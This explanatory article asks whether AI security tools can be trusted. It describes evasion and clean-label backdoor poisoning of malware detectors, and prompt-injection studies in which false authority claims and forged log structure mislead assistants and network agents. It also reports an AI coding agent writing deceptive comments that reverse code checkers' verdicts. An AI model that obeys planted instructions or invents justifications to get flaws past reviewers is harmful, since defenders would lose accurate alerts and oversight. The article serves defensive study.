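# Secure and ethical AI applications: can AI security tools themselves be trusted?

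## What makes an AI security tool secure and ethical?

An AI security tool is an artificial intelligence system used to defend computers, networks, buildings or people against attack. Examples include spam filters, software that sorts a bank's intrusion alerts, camera systems that scan for weapons at stadium gates, and programs that search other programs for flaws. Spam filters that learn from examples have existed for more than twenty years. Many newer tools run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can read and write both prose and code. Some of these tools can also act on what they read.

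People expect any AI application to withstand attack and to treat them properly. A security tool has to do both while handling material that attackers wrote, and it often has wide access to the systems it protects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats protecting AI systems and using them for defense as overlapping subjects in its draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025.

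### Three kinds of tool

A detector is a model that learns from examples and then labels each new file, event or image as harmful or harmless. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages people marked as junk and messages they kept, scores each new message, and sends anything above a threshold to the junk folder. The detector itself produces only a label, but someone has usually attached a consequence to that label.

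An analyst assistant is a language model that reads alerts and logs (records of activity on computers) and writes labels, summaries or advice for security staff. These staff usually work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, describes a centre with more alerts than its staff can easily handle. In this scenario, an AI platform compares records from user accounts, laptops, networks and cloud services, and shows a person the most important incidents. The Directorate also expects AI to combine scattered alerts and logs into one coherent account of an incident.

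A security agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands, testing systems or changing code. Google uses one called BigSleep to look for flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. *Fuzzers vs. AI*, by Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, compared six months of BigSleep's results with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer (a program that feeds software masses of generated inputs and watches for faults). BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. Project Zero thinks this method understates the overlap, and further experiments put it at roughly 60%. That still leaves many flaws that only one of the two approaches would find.

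A tool can move from one of these kinds to another without any change to its model. For example, an assistant that advises staff to lock an account becomes an agent once someone lets it lock the account itself.

### What "secure" means

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, describes an AI system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter the data or the system's behaviour without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Any program can lose these properties by accident, but security depends on whether they hold while someone is trying to break them. A claim of security is therefore incomplete unless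 it specifies what the attacker can see, what they can change and how many attempts they get.

Integrity covers more for a system that learns than for ordinary software. An attacker could keep altering a malicious file until a detector labels it harmless, without stealing a password, entering the server or changing the detector's code. In its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025) still classes this as an integrity violation, because the attacker has forced the model to produce the output that the attacker wanted. Attackers can also break confidentiality by querying a model until its outputs reveal details of its training data, and damage availability with inputs that slow the model down. An AI security tool could therefore be insecure even if the organisation using it protects its servers perfectly.

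NIST points out that widely used learning algorithms have no formal guarantee of security of the kind that some cryptography has. Engineers adopt most defences for these algorithms because they seem to work. Researchers also have a history of publishing defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attackers then break. A vendor who calls a detector or an assistant secure can usually claim only that it has withstood the attacks tried against it.

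### What "ethical" means

"Ethical" is vaguer, and is useful only when it refers to things an outsider could check. A security tool might, for example, classify an employee's 3 a.m. login as the use of a stolen password and lock the account.

If an AI security tool locks a night-shift nurse's account because activity at three in the morning looks unusual, it could cause harm by keeping the nurse from a patient's record. Comparing the tool's error rates across groups shows whether it is fair, or whether it wrongly locks out night workers or frequent travellers far more often than their colleagues. Privacy concerns the records the tool collects to establish each person's usual hours, who can read them, and how long the organisation keeps them. Accountability requires that the nurse can find out why the lock happened, and that an identifiable person can reverse it and answer for it. The Australian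 Signals Directorate places that responsibility on the human defender, even where AI supported the decision.

Finally, the vendor's claims should be honest. If it advertises 99% accuracy, it should say what data the tool was tested on and who ran the test. The Directorate warns buyers not to rely on a vendor's word, a demonstration or a brief trial, because none of these can show how well a tool will work in use. It suggests asking for figures from operational use, and asking which features work today and which exist only on the vendor's roadmap.

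These checks leave one thing open, which is how much harm or intrusion is acceptable in return for protection. NIST makes the same concession about its own list, and says that the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting. The list has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
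- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Security is one of the seven characteristics, and most of the ethical checks above correspond to others. None directly covers honest claims. The closest is validity, which requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST treats validity as the base for the rest. A detector that detects little can't be meaningfully secure or fair. The list comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary and which the agency is now revising.

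### Where the two demands pull apart

Security and ethics often have the same requirements. A tool that leaks the logs it reads, for example, fails at both. Monitoring is the standard example of a conflict between them. A system that records every login, message and opened file is more likely to notice an intruder using a stolen password, but those records also show in detail what staff do all day.

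Some of this conflict is avoidable. NIST borrows the idea of Pareto efficiency from optimisation, where a design is efficient if no available alternative improves one quality without making another worse. If a tool can catch just as many intruders from login times and locations as it does by reading everyone's messages, the organisation can stop reading the messages and protect privacy without giving up any security. It faces a real choice between privacy and security only after removing this sort of waste, and that choice usually has no mathematically best answer.

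According to NIST's taxonomy, an AI system optimised to resist manipulation may be less accurate and less fair, while one optimised for accuracy alone tends to be less resistant and less fair. A buyer who asks only whether a detector is hard to fool could end up with one that makes more mistakes about some people than about others.

A tool can also hurt people with no attacker involved. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a news report on the agency's plans, notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the definitions that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026 to separate such events from attacks. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. In a "control incident", the AI system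 causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. If an agent misbehaves because an attacker planted an instruction, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not count them as the primary cause of a control incident.

### Why defence is the hard case

The Australian Signals Directorate names three ways badly designed AI can give attackers new openings: excessive access to systems, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. A security tool is liable to have all three problems because its job tends to call for broad access, data from untrusted sources and automated responses.

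AI security tools take input from attackers. A malware detector is built to examine hostile files, which an accounting program may receive only occasionally. Even a log of failed logins often records whatever username the visitor typed, so an AI assistant that reads the log may be reading text an intruder chose.

Access is the next problem, because a security tool needs to reach the systems it inspects. The Directorate describes an organisation that uses AI for red teaming, which means testing a system with authorised attacks. The organisation gives the model relatively broad permissions, along with data on its architecture, user accounts and known weaknesses. The model then combines a harmless-looking misconfiguration, an excessive permission and a minor software flaw into a workable route for an attack. This route would be as valuable to an intruder who obtained the model's output as it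 is to the defenders.

An AI security tool's verdict can lead an analyst to close a case, a program to delete a file, or a manager to question an employee. In the Directorate's operations-centre scenario, staff gradually gain confidence in the platform's ability to suppress false alarms. That ability is a large part of why anyone would buy the platform, but staff may never examine the alerts it suppresses, so an attacker who can influence the suppression has a good chance of going undetected. The Directorate lists overreliance and oversight fatigue among the risks of using AI. Psychologists call part of this problem automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

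Security tools differ from ordinary email assistants only in degree, since both read strangers' text and can open private files. But the difference matters because security tools routinely receive hostile input, and a successful attack on one can also stop it from raising alerts.

Antivirus software had this problem well before language models arrived. Ormandy (2016), writing for Google's Project Zero, published flaws in products from Symantec, which also sold the Norton brand. A scanner has to unpack a compressed program to see inside it, and the code that does this is complicated and easy to get wrong. Symantec ran some of that code in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a malformed file could corrupt memory. Because the product intercepted all file activity, an attacker only had to email the file to a victim, who did not need to open it. Ormandy called the flaws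 "as bad as it gets" and described antivirus as a significant trade-off because it gives attackers more places to strike.

US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, counted 24 affected products in *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016). *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability*, from CERT-EU, the emergency team of the EU's institutions, describes a flaw in Microsoft's malware scanner that an attacker could also trigger with an unopened email.

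The parallel with AI is limited because these flaws were programming errors, which a vendor can patch, as Symantec did. US-CERT knew of no attacks that had used the flaws and advised patching the products immediately, which suggests that it still thought them worth running. The parallel does hold for the tool's position, since an AI security tool also opens everything that arrives and does so with high privileges.

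### Four words for what goes wrong

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a detector labels it harmless. The change can be tiny, and the file or message remains harmful. Spam filters were among the first targets. NIST recounts that researchers showed in 2004 how to get messages past the simple machine-learning filters of the time.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from so that it later errs in the attacker's favour. The first known cases were also attacks on computer defences, in 2006 on systems that generated signatures (identifying patterns) for self-spreading malicious programs, and in 2008 on spam filters.

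In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text. Current defences do not fully protect against it, and NIST suggests that designers may want to assume such attacks will be possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of its taxonomy that focuses on attacks against AI agents, with comments open until December 18.

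A false positive occurs when a tool flags a harmless event or person as a threat, which can happen without an attacker. Because real attacks are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. For example, if a detector checks a million events a day, ten of which are real attacks, and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless events, staff will get about a thousand false alarms a day and at most ten true ones.

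## How can attackers fool or corrupt a learning detector?

Like a spam filter, a malware detector turns each input into a list of numbers, combines them into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. An attacker can evade the detector by changing a malicious program so that its score falls below the threshold, or poison the detector's training data so that it scores programs wrongly. The changed program must still run, which complicates evasion.

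### From file to verdict

Malware detectors represent each file as a set of numbers called features. Detectors that check a file before it runs usually rely on static features, which software can read without executing the file. EMBER, a public benchmark for Windows programs, records features such as the file's size, the functions it imports, the number of web addresses in its text and how often each byte value occurs. Its 2018 version describes every file with 2,381 numbers. Detectors can instead run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, and watch what it does. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this takes more time and equipment, and that malware can check whether it is being monitored.

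Training produces the rule that turns features into a score. In a linear detector, the simplest kind, every feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present. Features that appeared mostly in malware during training tend to get positive weights, and those that appeared mostly in harmless programs tend to get negative ones. Decision trees and neural networks combine features in more complicated ways but also produce a single score.

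Someone then has to pick the threshold, the score at which the detector flags a file as malware. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) used 0.871 for EMBER's detector, which scores files from 0 to 1. EMBER's developers reported that their first version caught about 93% of malware while wrongly flagging fewer than one in a thousand harmless files, and about 98% when they allowed up to one in a hundred.

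Suppose a linear detector has a threshold of 4 and examines a program that steals passwords. The program reads the browser's saved passwords (+2), launches itself whenever the computer starts (+1.5) and sends data to an unfamiliar server (+1.5). It scores 5, so the detector flags it. The detector has also learned a weight of −0.5 for each of three other features, such as a long help text, that occur mostly in harmless software. If the attacker adds all three to the program, the score falls to 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and the detector labels the program harmless, though it still steals passwords.

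In general, let f(x) be the score of a file x, τ the threshold, and T(x) the set of changed versions of x that still do what the attacker needs. The attacker starts with a file that scores at least τ and looks for

x′ in T(x) such that f(x′) < τ.

Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no permitted change to any file can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. This guarantee covers only the changes listed in T. Research on image recognition usually limits the attacker to tiny changes, because a person would notice large ones. People rarely look at a program's bytes, so a malware writer can easily double the size of a file.

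### Why real programs are harder to change

An attacker can't edit the feature list directly and has to change the program itself. In the example, changing "sends data to an unfamiliar server" from 1 to 0 would lower the score from 5 to 3.5, but a program without that feature can't send the stolen passwords anywhere. Adding a function might also bring in several new features, some of them suspicious. Researchers call this difficulty the inverse mapping problem, since there is often no way to turn a desired list of features back into a working program.

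*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions that an attack using real programs must meet. The attacker must be able to make each change, the program must keep its behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and the changes must survive any cleaning the defender does before extracting features. For Android apps, the usual way to meet these conditions is to copy self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps into the malicious one, which only adds features and so leaves the harmful code unchanged.

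An attacker can sometimes fool a detector just by adding text to a malicious file. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. They found that it relied heavily on strings, the pieces of text inside a file, and was strongly biased in favour of one particular computer game. They appended selected strings to malicious files and changed nothing else. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they reported that this worked for all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

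BlackBerry (2019), which owned the product, disputed part of this, saying that the bypass was not universal and affected one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to notice when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public note on the flaw, gives the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure as 50%. The difference matters little when an attempt takes almost no effort. The Center expected the fixes to stop the published strings, but thought that the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

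### How well evasion works now

Ashkenazy and Zini studied the product closely before attacking it. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave their attacking program much less information: only whether the target had flagged an app, with no score. They first trained the program on a substitute detector built from different data. At each step, it either added one fragment of harmless code or submitted the app for a verdict, and it received a reward for getting through and a small penalty for everything else. They tested it against seven Android detectors and three feature lists, in 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. On average, 78.8% of the malware got through within 20 submissions. When the substitute and the target shared a design, 96.6% got through, after fewer than four submissions on average.

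When the same program chose its moves at random, 59.4% still got through, so most of the attack's success came from having a large stock of harmless code to add. The targets were research detectors, and the researchers calculated each fragment's effect on the features in advance instead of rebuilding every app.

Košťál and Jureček used several automatic tools to alter real Windows malware and kept the best altered version of each file. Of the 18,750 files in one group that EMBER's 2018 detector had caught, 98.4% got past it after alteration. The altered files were much less successful against commercial products. Most of ten leading antivirus products resisted them, though some other products on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines, were highly vulnerable. The researchers did not check that every altered program still worked, and vendors may configure their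 engines differently on VirusTotal than in the products they sell. A high evasion rate against a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how easily attackers could evade the software on an office computer.

Attackers can also try to evade detection by using a language model to rewrite malware's source code. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), researchers did this with ten malware samples and measured the share of antivirus engines that flagged the results. For five samples, every variant had a lower detection rate than the original. One sample's rate fell from 72% to an average of 41%, but another's fell only from 88% to 81%.

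### Forbidding negative weights

In the worked example, the attack succeeds because harmless-looking features can cancel out suspicious ones. If the designer forbids negative weights, the three added features contribute at least zero each, so the score stays at 5 or rises, and adding more material cannot lower it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed this constraint for neural networks, with malware detection as a main use. Gimenez and colleagues prove more generally that if the attacker's changes can only increase the features, and the score never falls when a feature increases, then the detector is robust against those changes.

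A detector without negative weights has trouble with legitimate programs that look a bit like malware. A password manager, for example, might also read the browser's saved passwords, start with the computer and contact its maker's server. With negative weights, its help text and two other ordinary features lower its score from 5 to 3.5, and the detector correctly clears it. Without negative weights, it scores 5, the same as the password thief. The designer must then either raise the threshold and miss the thief, or keep it and flag the password manager.

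Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this drawback on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, gave them a small number of newly labelled apps each month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their main measure was F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

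| Design | F1 without the constraint | F1 when additions can never lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| New design (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

After an attacker added code, the constrained detectors still caught all the malware they had caught before. Without the constraint, an attacker who knew the model got at least 95% of previously detected malware past nearly every detector.

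MalSets makes a better trade-off by changing how the detector combines evidence. An ordinary neural network adds up the contributions of all features, so a negative one can cancel a positive one. MalSets calculates 200 values for each feature separately and keeps the highest of each across the whole app. A new feature can raise one of these maximums but can't lower it, so only the last step, which turns the maximums into a score, needs non-negative weights. MalSets also accepts any text string as a feature, whereas the older detectors work from a fixed list of 10,000 strings that covers only about a quarter of what a typical app contains. It still scores almost ten points lower with the constraint than without it. The constraint protects only against additions, and Herzog and colleagues left out attackers who remove or disguise the suspicious parts, which real malware writers can sometimes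 do.

The choice of features matters as much as the weights. EMBER records the proportion of each byte value in a file, and an attacker can lower any proportion by adding other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks, allowing a minute for each, on 200 malware files that each detector had caught. Boosted trees using EMBER's features resisted attack on 75% of the files without the constraint and 73.5% with it, so the constraint alone did not help. They then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce. With these, the constrained trees withstood every attack, but their ROC AUC, the probability of scoring a random malicious file above a random harmless one, was 76%, against 92% without the constraint. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best on the 40 features, with an AUC of 94.6% and 98.5% of files resisting attack. It has no formal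 guarantee, but a buyer might reasonably prefer it.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training takes a different approach. The designer attacks the detector, adds the successful evasions to the training data with the label "malicious", trains again, and repeats. Formally, the designer looks for the detector f that minimises

the average over training files x of [ the largest loss(f(x′)) over x′ in T(x) ],

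where the loss measures how wrong the verdict is. The attacker picks the worst change inside the brackets, and the designer then adjusts the detector to cope with it.

McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against their own attack program for 15 rounds. An attacker with full access to the hardened detector then succeeded against 9.9% of malware on average, and a different attack that the detectors had never trained on succeeded against 16.3%. The training attack has to be varied. When the detectors were hardened with an older attack that always takes the best next step, the researchers' own program still succeeded 62.4% of the time. Hardening also lowered F1 on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

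The protection depends heavily on which code fragments the attacker has. In a further experiment, the researchers trained detectors against only half of their code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while an attacker with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Anyone can collect new fragments from new harmless apps, so the benefit will probably fade if a vendor hardens a detector only once.

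### Why detectors age

A detector also loses accuracy when nobody is attacking it. It is trained on software from one period, but both harmful and harmless programs keep changing as developers adopt new libraries and functions. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not appear in the training year. Some of this change comes from malware writers trying to avoid detection.

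The decline can be steep. The seven Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 80.4 in the first month after training, but only 26.7 across three years. The second figure is an "area under time", which *DRMD* (2025) defines as

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (P(k) + P(k+1)) / 2,

where P(k) is the detector's performance in period k and N is the number of periods. It is the average height of the performance curve, and it means little unless all the training data is older than the test data, a rule that evaluations sometimes break.

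Other tests also found that detectors get worse over time, but at different rates. In *Moirae* (2026), an Android detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 61.5% accurate on apps from 2021. Windows detectors seem to have declined more slowly in *AsmRAG* (2026), where EMBER's F1 fell from 94.8 on files from mid-2023 to 90.5 on files from the second half of 2024. These tests differ in platform, period and probably in the mix of harmful and harmless files, so they can't show how fast a typical detector declines. Both papers also promote a newer design that declined less, so their authors have some reason to stress the older detectors' decline.

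The standard remedy is retraining. McFadden and colleagues simulated an analyst who labels the 400 apps each month that the detector is least sure about. Retraining on these labels raised the three-year F1 from 26.7 to 49.8, but it also weakened the protection gained from earlier adversarial training. After that training, an attacker with full access could get almost no malware past the detector, but the monthly updates raised the attacker's success rate to 19.4%. When the researchers added new attacks to each monthly update, F1 was 49.0 and the success rate was 0.6%. The attacker never adapted to the updated detectors, so 0.6% is probably a best case.

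### Corrupting the training data

Vendors need a steady supply of labelled files to retrain their detectors, and they get many of them from outsiders. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement. Anyone, including an attacker, can submit files to a shared threat platform, which labels them by running a set of antivirus engines. Security companies buy the results because they need tens or hundreds of millions of examples, too many to inspect individually.

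The attacker doesn't control the labels, so Severi and colleagues designed an attack that leaves them correct. It plants a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The attacker gives harmless programs the same unusual combination of feature values and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the combination with harmless software. The attacker later adds the combination to malware. In the scoring example, the trigger might acquire a weight of −3, lowering the password thief's score from 5 to 2. The method finds influential features with software that engineers normally use to explain a model's decisions. Severi and colleagues also built a tool that put the trigger into Windows programs without breaking them.

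Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, measured a version of this attack on newer Windows data, with poisoned files making up 1% of the training set. In the strongest setting, where the poisoned files were harmless ones that resembled malware, 99.1% of the malware that a clean detector would have caught got through once it carried the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed at 98.8%, so a routine accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. The attack's success rate fell to 15.7% when the harmless files were chosen at random.

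Defenders can search the training data for odd records before using it. Utomo and colleagues tried a filter called Isolation Forest, which picks out records that are easy to separate from the rest. It found all the planted files in the strongest attack, because the trigger used rare values. When a subtler trigger used values that tend to occur together, the filter found only about 10% of the planted files, and 98.9% of the triggered malware still got through. The researchers changed feature lists without building working programs, and they tested one type of model. An attacker with real files would face the constraints described earlier, so 98.9% is closer to an upper limit than to the rate to expect in practice.

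Non-negative weights would stop a trigger from subtracting points, but Herzog and colleagues warn that their design does not prevent poisoning. For example, an attacker could submit many harmless programs that read saved passwords, shrinking the weight on that feature from 2 towards zero.

Mislabelled files do damage with even less planning. A malware writer releases a program that evades today's detectors, those detectors label it harmless, and the next detector learns from that label. Košťál and Jureček simulated this by adding altered malware, labelled harmless, to a new detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that evaded the detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at about 99.6 throughout. That score was high partly because the collection had few malware families and many similar files. A detector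 trained on a more varied collection missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning.

Adding the same altered malware, correctly labeled as malicious, generally reduced evasion on both collections, as adversarial training would. On the less varied collection, the additions still mostly helped when a tenth of them were mislabeled. When a fifth were mislabeled, evasion rose above its starting level for every amount the researchers added.

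## What happens when the tool reads text written by an attacker?

To get past a detector, an attacker has to alter the features it measures. Analyst assistants and security agents read ordinary language, so an attacker can put instructions in the text they read. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require altering the model or its training data, or stealing a password.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and evidence apart

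Suppose a security operations centre uses an AI assistant to check requests to a company's website. For each request, the assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log entry, and sends them to the model as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). Markers show where each part starts, but they are also tokens in that sequence.

Most language models process this sequence with an operation called attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace prompt injection back to its formula:

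Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these lists for the whole sequence. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing the scores by the square root of d_k, the length of a key, stops them from growing too large, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1 for each token. Each token then receives the weighted average of the values.

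The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token, so words from a stranger's web request can shape the answer as much as the developer's instructions do. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the model can't completely ignore any passage it has read. Training can teach a model to give less weight to text marked as data, but results have varied widely between experiments.

Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form became part of a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Cohen (2026) makes the same comparison for AI scanners in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. Language models, however, have no separate channel for the suspect file.

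### Why logs carry the attacker's words

An attacker who hides a message in a document or web page depends on the victim's software opening it. Logs are easier to reach because a server records text that visitors supply, including usernames, requested addresses and browser names. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that a single request can carry both an intrusion attempt and a message to the model that will assess it.

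Decoys increase a tool's exposure to attacker-written text. Defenders set up fake servers or storage folders because only an intruder has much reason to touch them. If a decoy lets visitors write files, the intruder can write any text they like and expect the defender to read it. The framework in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats the decoy's log as untrusted input. Its developers think this assumption is unusual in their field and should become standard.

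### How often a planted message works

Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each combination they tested, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as password guessing and attempts to extract data from a database. They put a message in one field of each malicious entry. The model then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. It could not run commands or change anything, so a successful message could only mislead whoever relied on the answer.

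They tried four kinds of message:

- a plain order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that a security manager had cleared the traffic
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log followed by a finished verdict
- an order dressed up to look like encoded data

They also tried four set-ups. One simply gave the model the log. Another put each field inside labels and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the labels and added either a filter that replaced suspicious wording or a restriction that made the model choose from a few fixed answers. Three jobs, four messages and four set-ups made 48 combinations.

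The order disguised as encoded data never worked. The plain order never changed a label, and it succeeded in at most 15% of cases in the other tasks. Pandey and Bhujang think this is because developers train their models to resist that well-known phrase. The model could also recognise the attacks, since it labelled none of those 120 entries benign. The other two messages succeeded much more often.

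| Job and message | Success with no defence (%) | Labelled fields (%) | Labels and word filter (%) | Labels and fixed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Labelling, forged structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summaries, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summaries, forged structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Advice, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
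| Advice, forged structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
| Average of all 12 combinations | 26.6 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

With no defence, the model classified 68% of malicious entries as benign when they included a false claim of authority. Labelling the fields cut this to 15%, but the rate was 22% with the word filter and 33% with fixed answers. Each combination had 120 attacks, so the main figures are uncertain by about 7 to 9 points. The gap between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the rise to 33% probably isn't. Restricting the answers only takes effect after the model has read the false claim, so it can prevent a strange answer, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

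Summaries were the most vulnerable. With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of them. The model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None of the corrupted summaries contained an explicit "benign" verdict, so a program that scanned for that word would have missed them all. An attacker can influence a summary in more ways than a label because the model has to decide what to mention and how strongly to put it.

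The average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%, but both figures include the two messages that rarely or never worked, which an attacker would soon stop using. For false authority and forged structure alone, the averages are 50.5% with no defence and 23.5% with fixed answers. The success rate would probably have been higher if Pandey and Bhujang had let the attacker see each result and rewrite the message.

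These rates might not apply to the assistants that companies use today. Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model on synthetic logs. Real logging systems cut long entries short and change some characters, which could help or hurt an attacker. Such results also go out of date quickly. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published findings predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labeller, but the real rate was zero. Newer models may also resist false claims of authority, so the study is better evidence about which attacks to test than about how often they succeed.

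### When the model chooses an action

A false summary has to mislead a person before it does harm, but an agent that manages a network can act on false text directly. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 invented scenarios. In each one, a model received a legitimate task along with a support ticket, alert, log extract or chat message, and chose one of six simulated tools. Their functions ranged from reading logs to changing the network's configuration.

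Eighty scenarios contained an attack. In half of these, the planted text was a blunt instruction to ignore policy or make a change at once. In the other half, it was a plausible claim, such as that a manager had approved the change or that an emergency had suspended the usual rules. Three freely available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each ran every scenario, for a total of 240 attacks.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, all attacks (%) | Blunt orders (%) | Plausible claims (%) |
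|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 67.5 | 97.5 |
| Warning before the text | 25.6 | 13.5 | 37.8 |
| Warning before and after it | 21.7 | 10.8 | 32.5 |
| Markers around the text | 18.3 | 8.3 | 28.3 |
| Second call to the same model as a judge | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The judge saw the task and the proposed action but not the ticket or alert, which kept most of the attacker's words away from it. It still let through one attack in ten because it couldn't look up whether anyone had really approved a change. Shayoni and colleagues blocked every attack only when they used an ordinary program to check changes against approval records. This check limits what a misled agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to mislead.

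The averages hide large differences between models. With markers around the untrusted text, Llama 3.1 took an unsafe action in 1.3% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 48.8%. A company that tested a defence on one model and then switched to another could lose most of its protection, even with the same prompt. The warnings also worked better against some attack goals than others. When the planted text asked for a map of the internal network instead of a configuration change, the model still complied in 11 of 12 runs with a warning in place.

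These models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and each test ended after one action. An agent that reads several sources before acting could catch a false claim by checking another source, but it could also read a second planted message.

Agents that keep cloud systems running face a similar problem, because they diagnose faults from records that outsiders can influence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests left misleading records that led agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the records according to their known structure blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal work. This is probably easier than filtering out suspicious words, since a program can check a field against its expected contents without having to predict an attacker's wording.

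### False evidence in program code

Companies also use language models to check code for vulnerabilities before it goes into a product. Programmers leave comments in code, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. The model reads these comments, so an attacker can write one arguing that a flaw is harmless.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested four language-model code checkers on 125 flaws. In each case, a program used a memory address without checking that it pointed to anything, which can crash the software. An AI coding agent, acting as the attacker, wrote the flawed code and submitted it. If the checker found the flaw, the agent read the checker's explanation and identified the assumption that the verdict depended on. It then added a comment claiming that another part of the software made the problem impossible. The checker couldn't see that part, so it couldn't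 verify the claim. The agent could rewrite its comments for up to five rounds.

Before the attack, the checkers correctly flagged 105 to 115 of the 125 flaws. The comments then reversed 91.2% to 100% of those correct verdicts, without any change to the code itself. About ten queries were enough to reverse more than half of the verdicts on every checker.

The style of the comment affected how often the attack worked. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested ten styles across all four checkers. An invented step-by-step security analysis succeeded 81.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a plain one-line note. Invented reports from well-known analysis tools also did slightly better than the plain note. Invented test results succeeded only 46.4% of the time. One checker's output included the sensible objection that passing tests might not cover every situation, but objections like this rarely appeared in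 response to the other styles.

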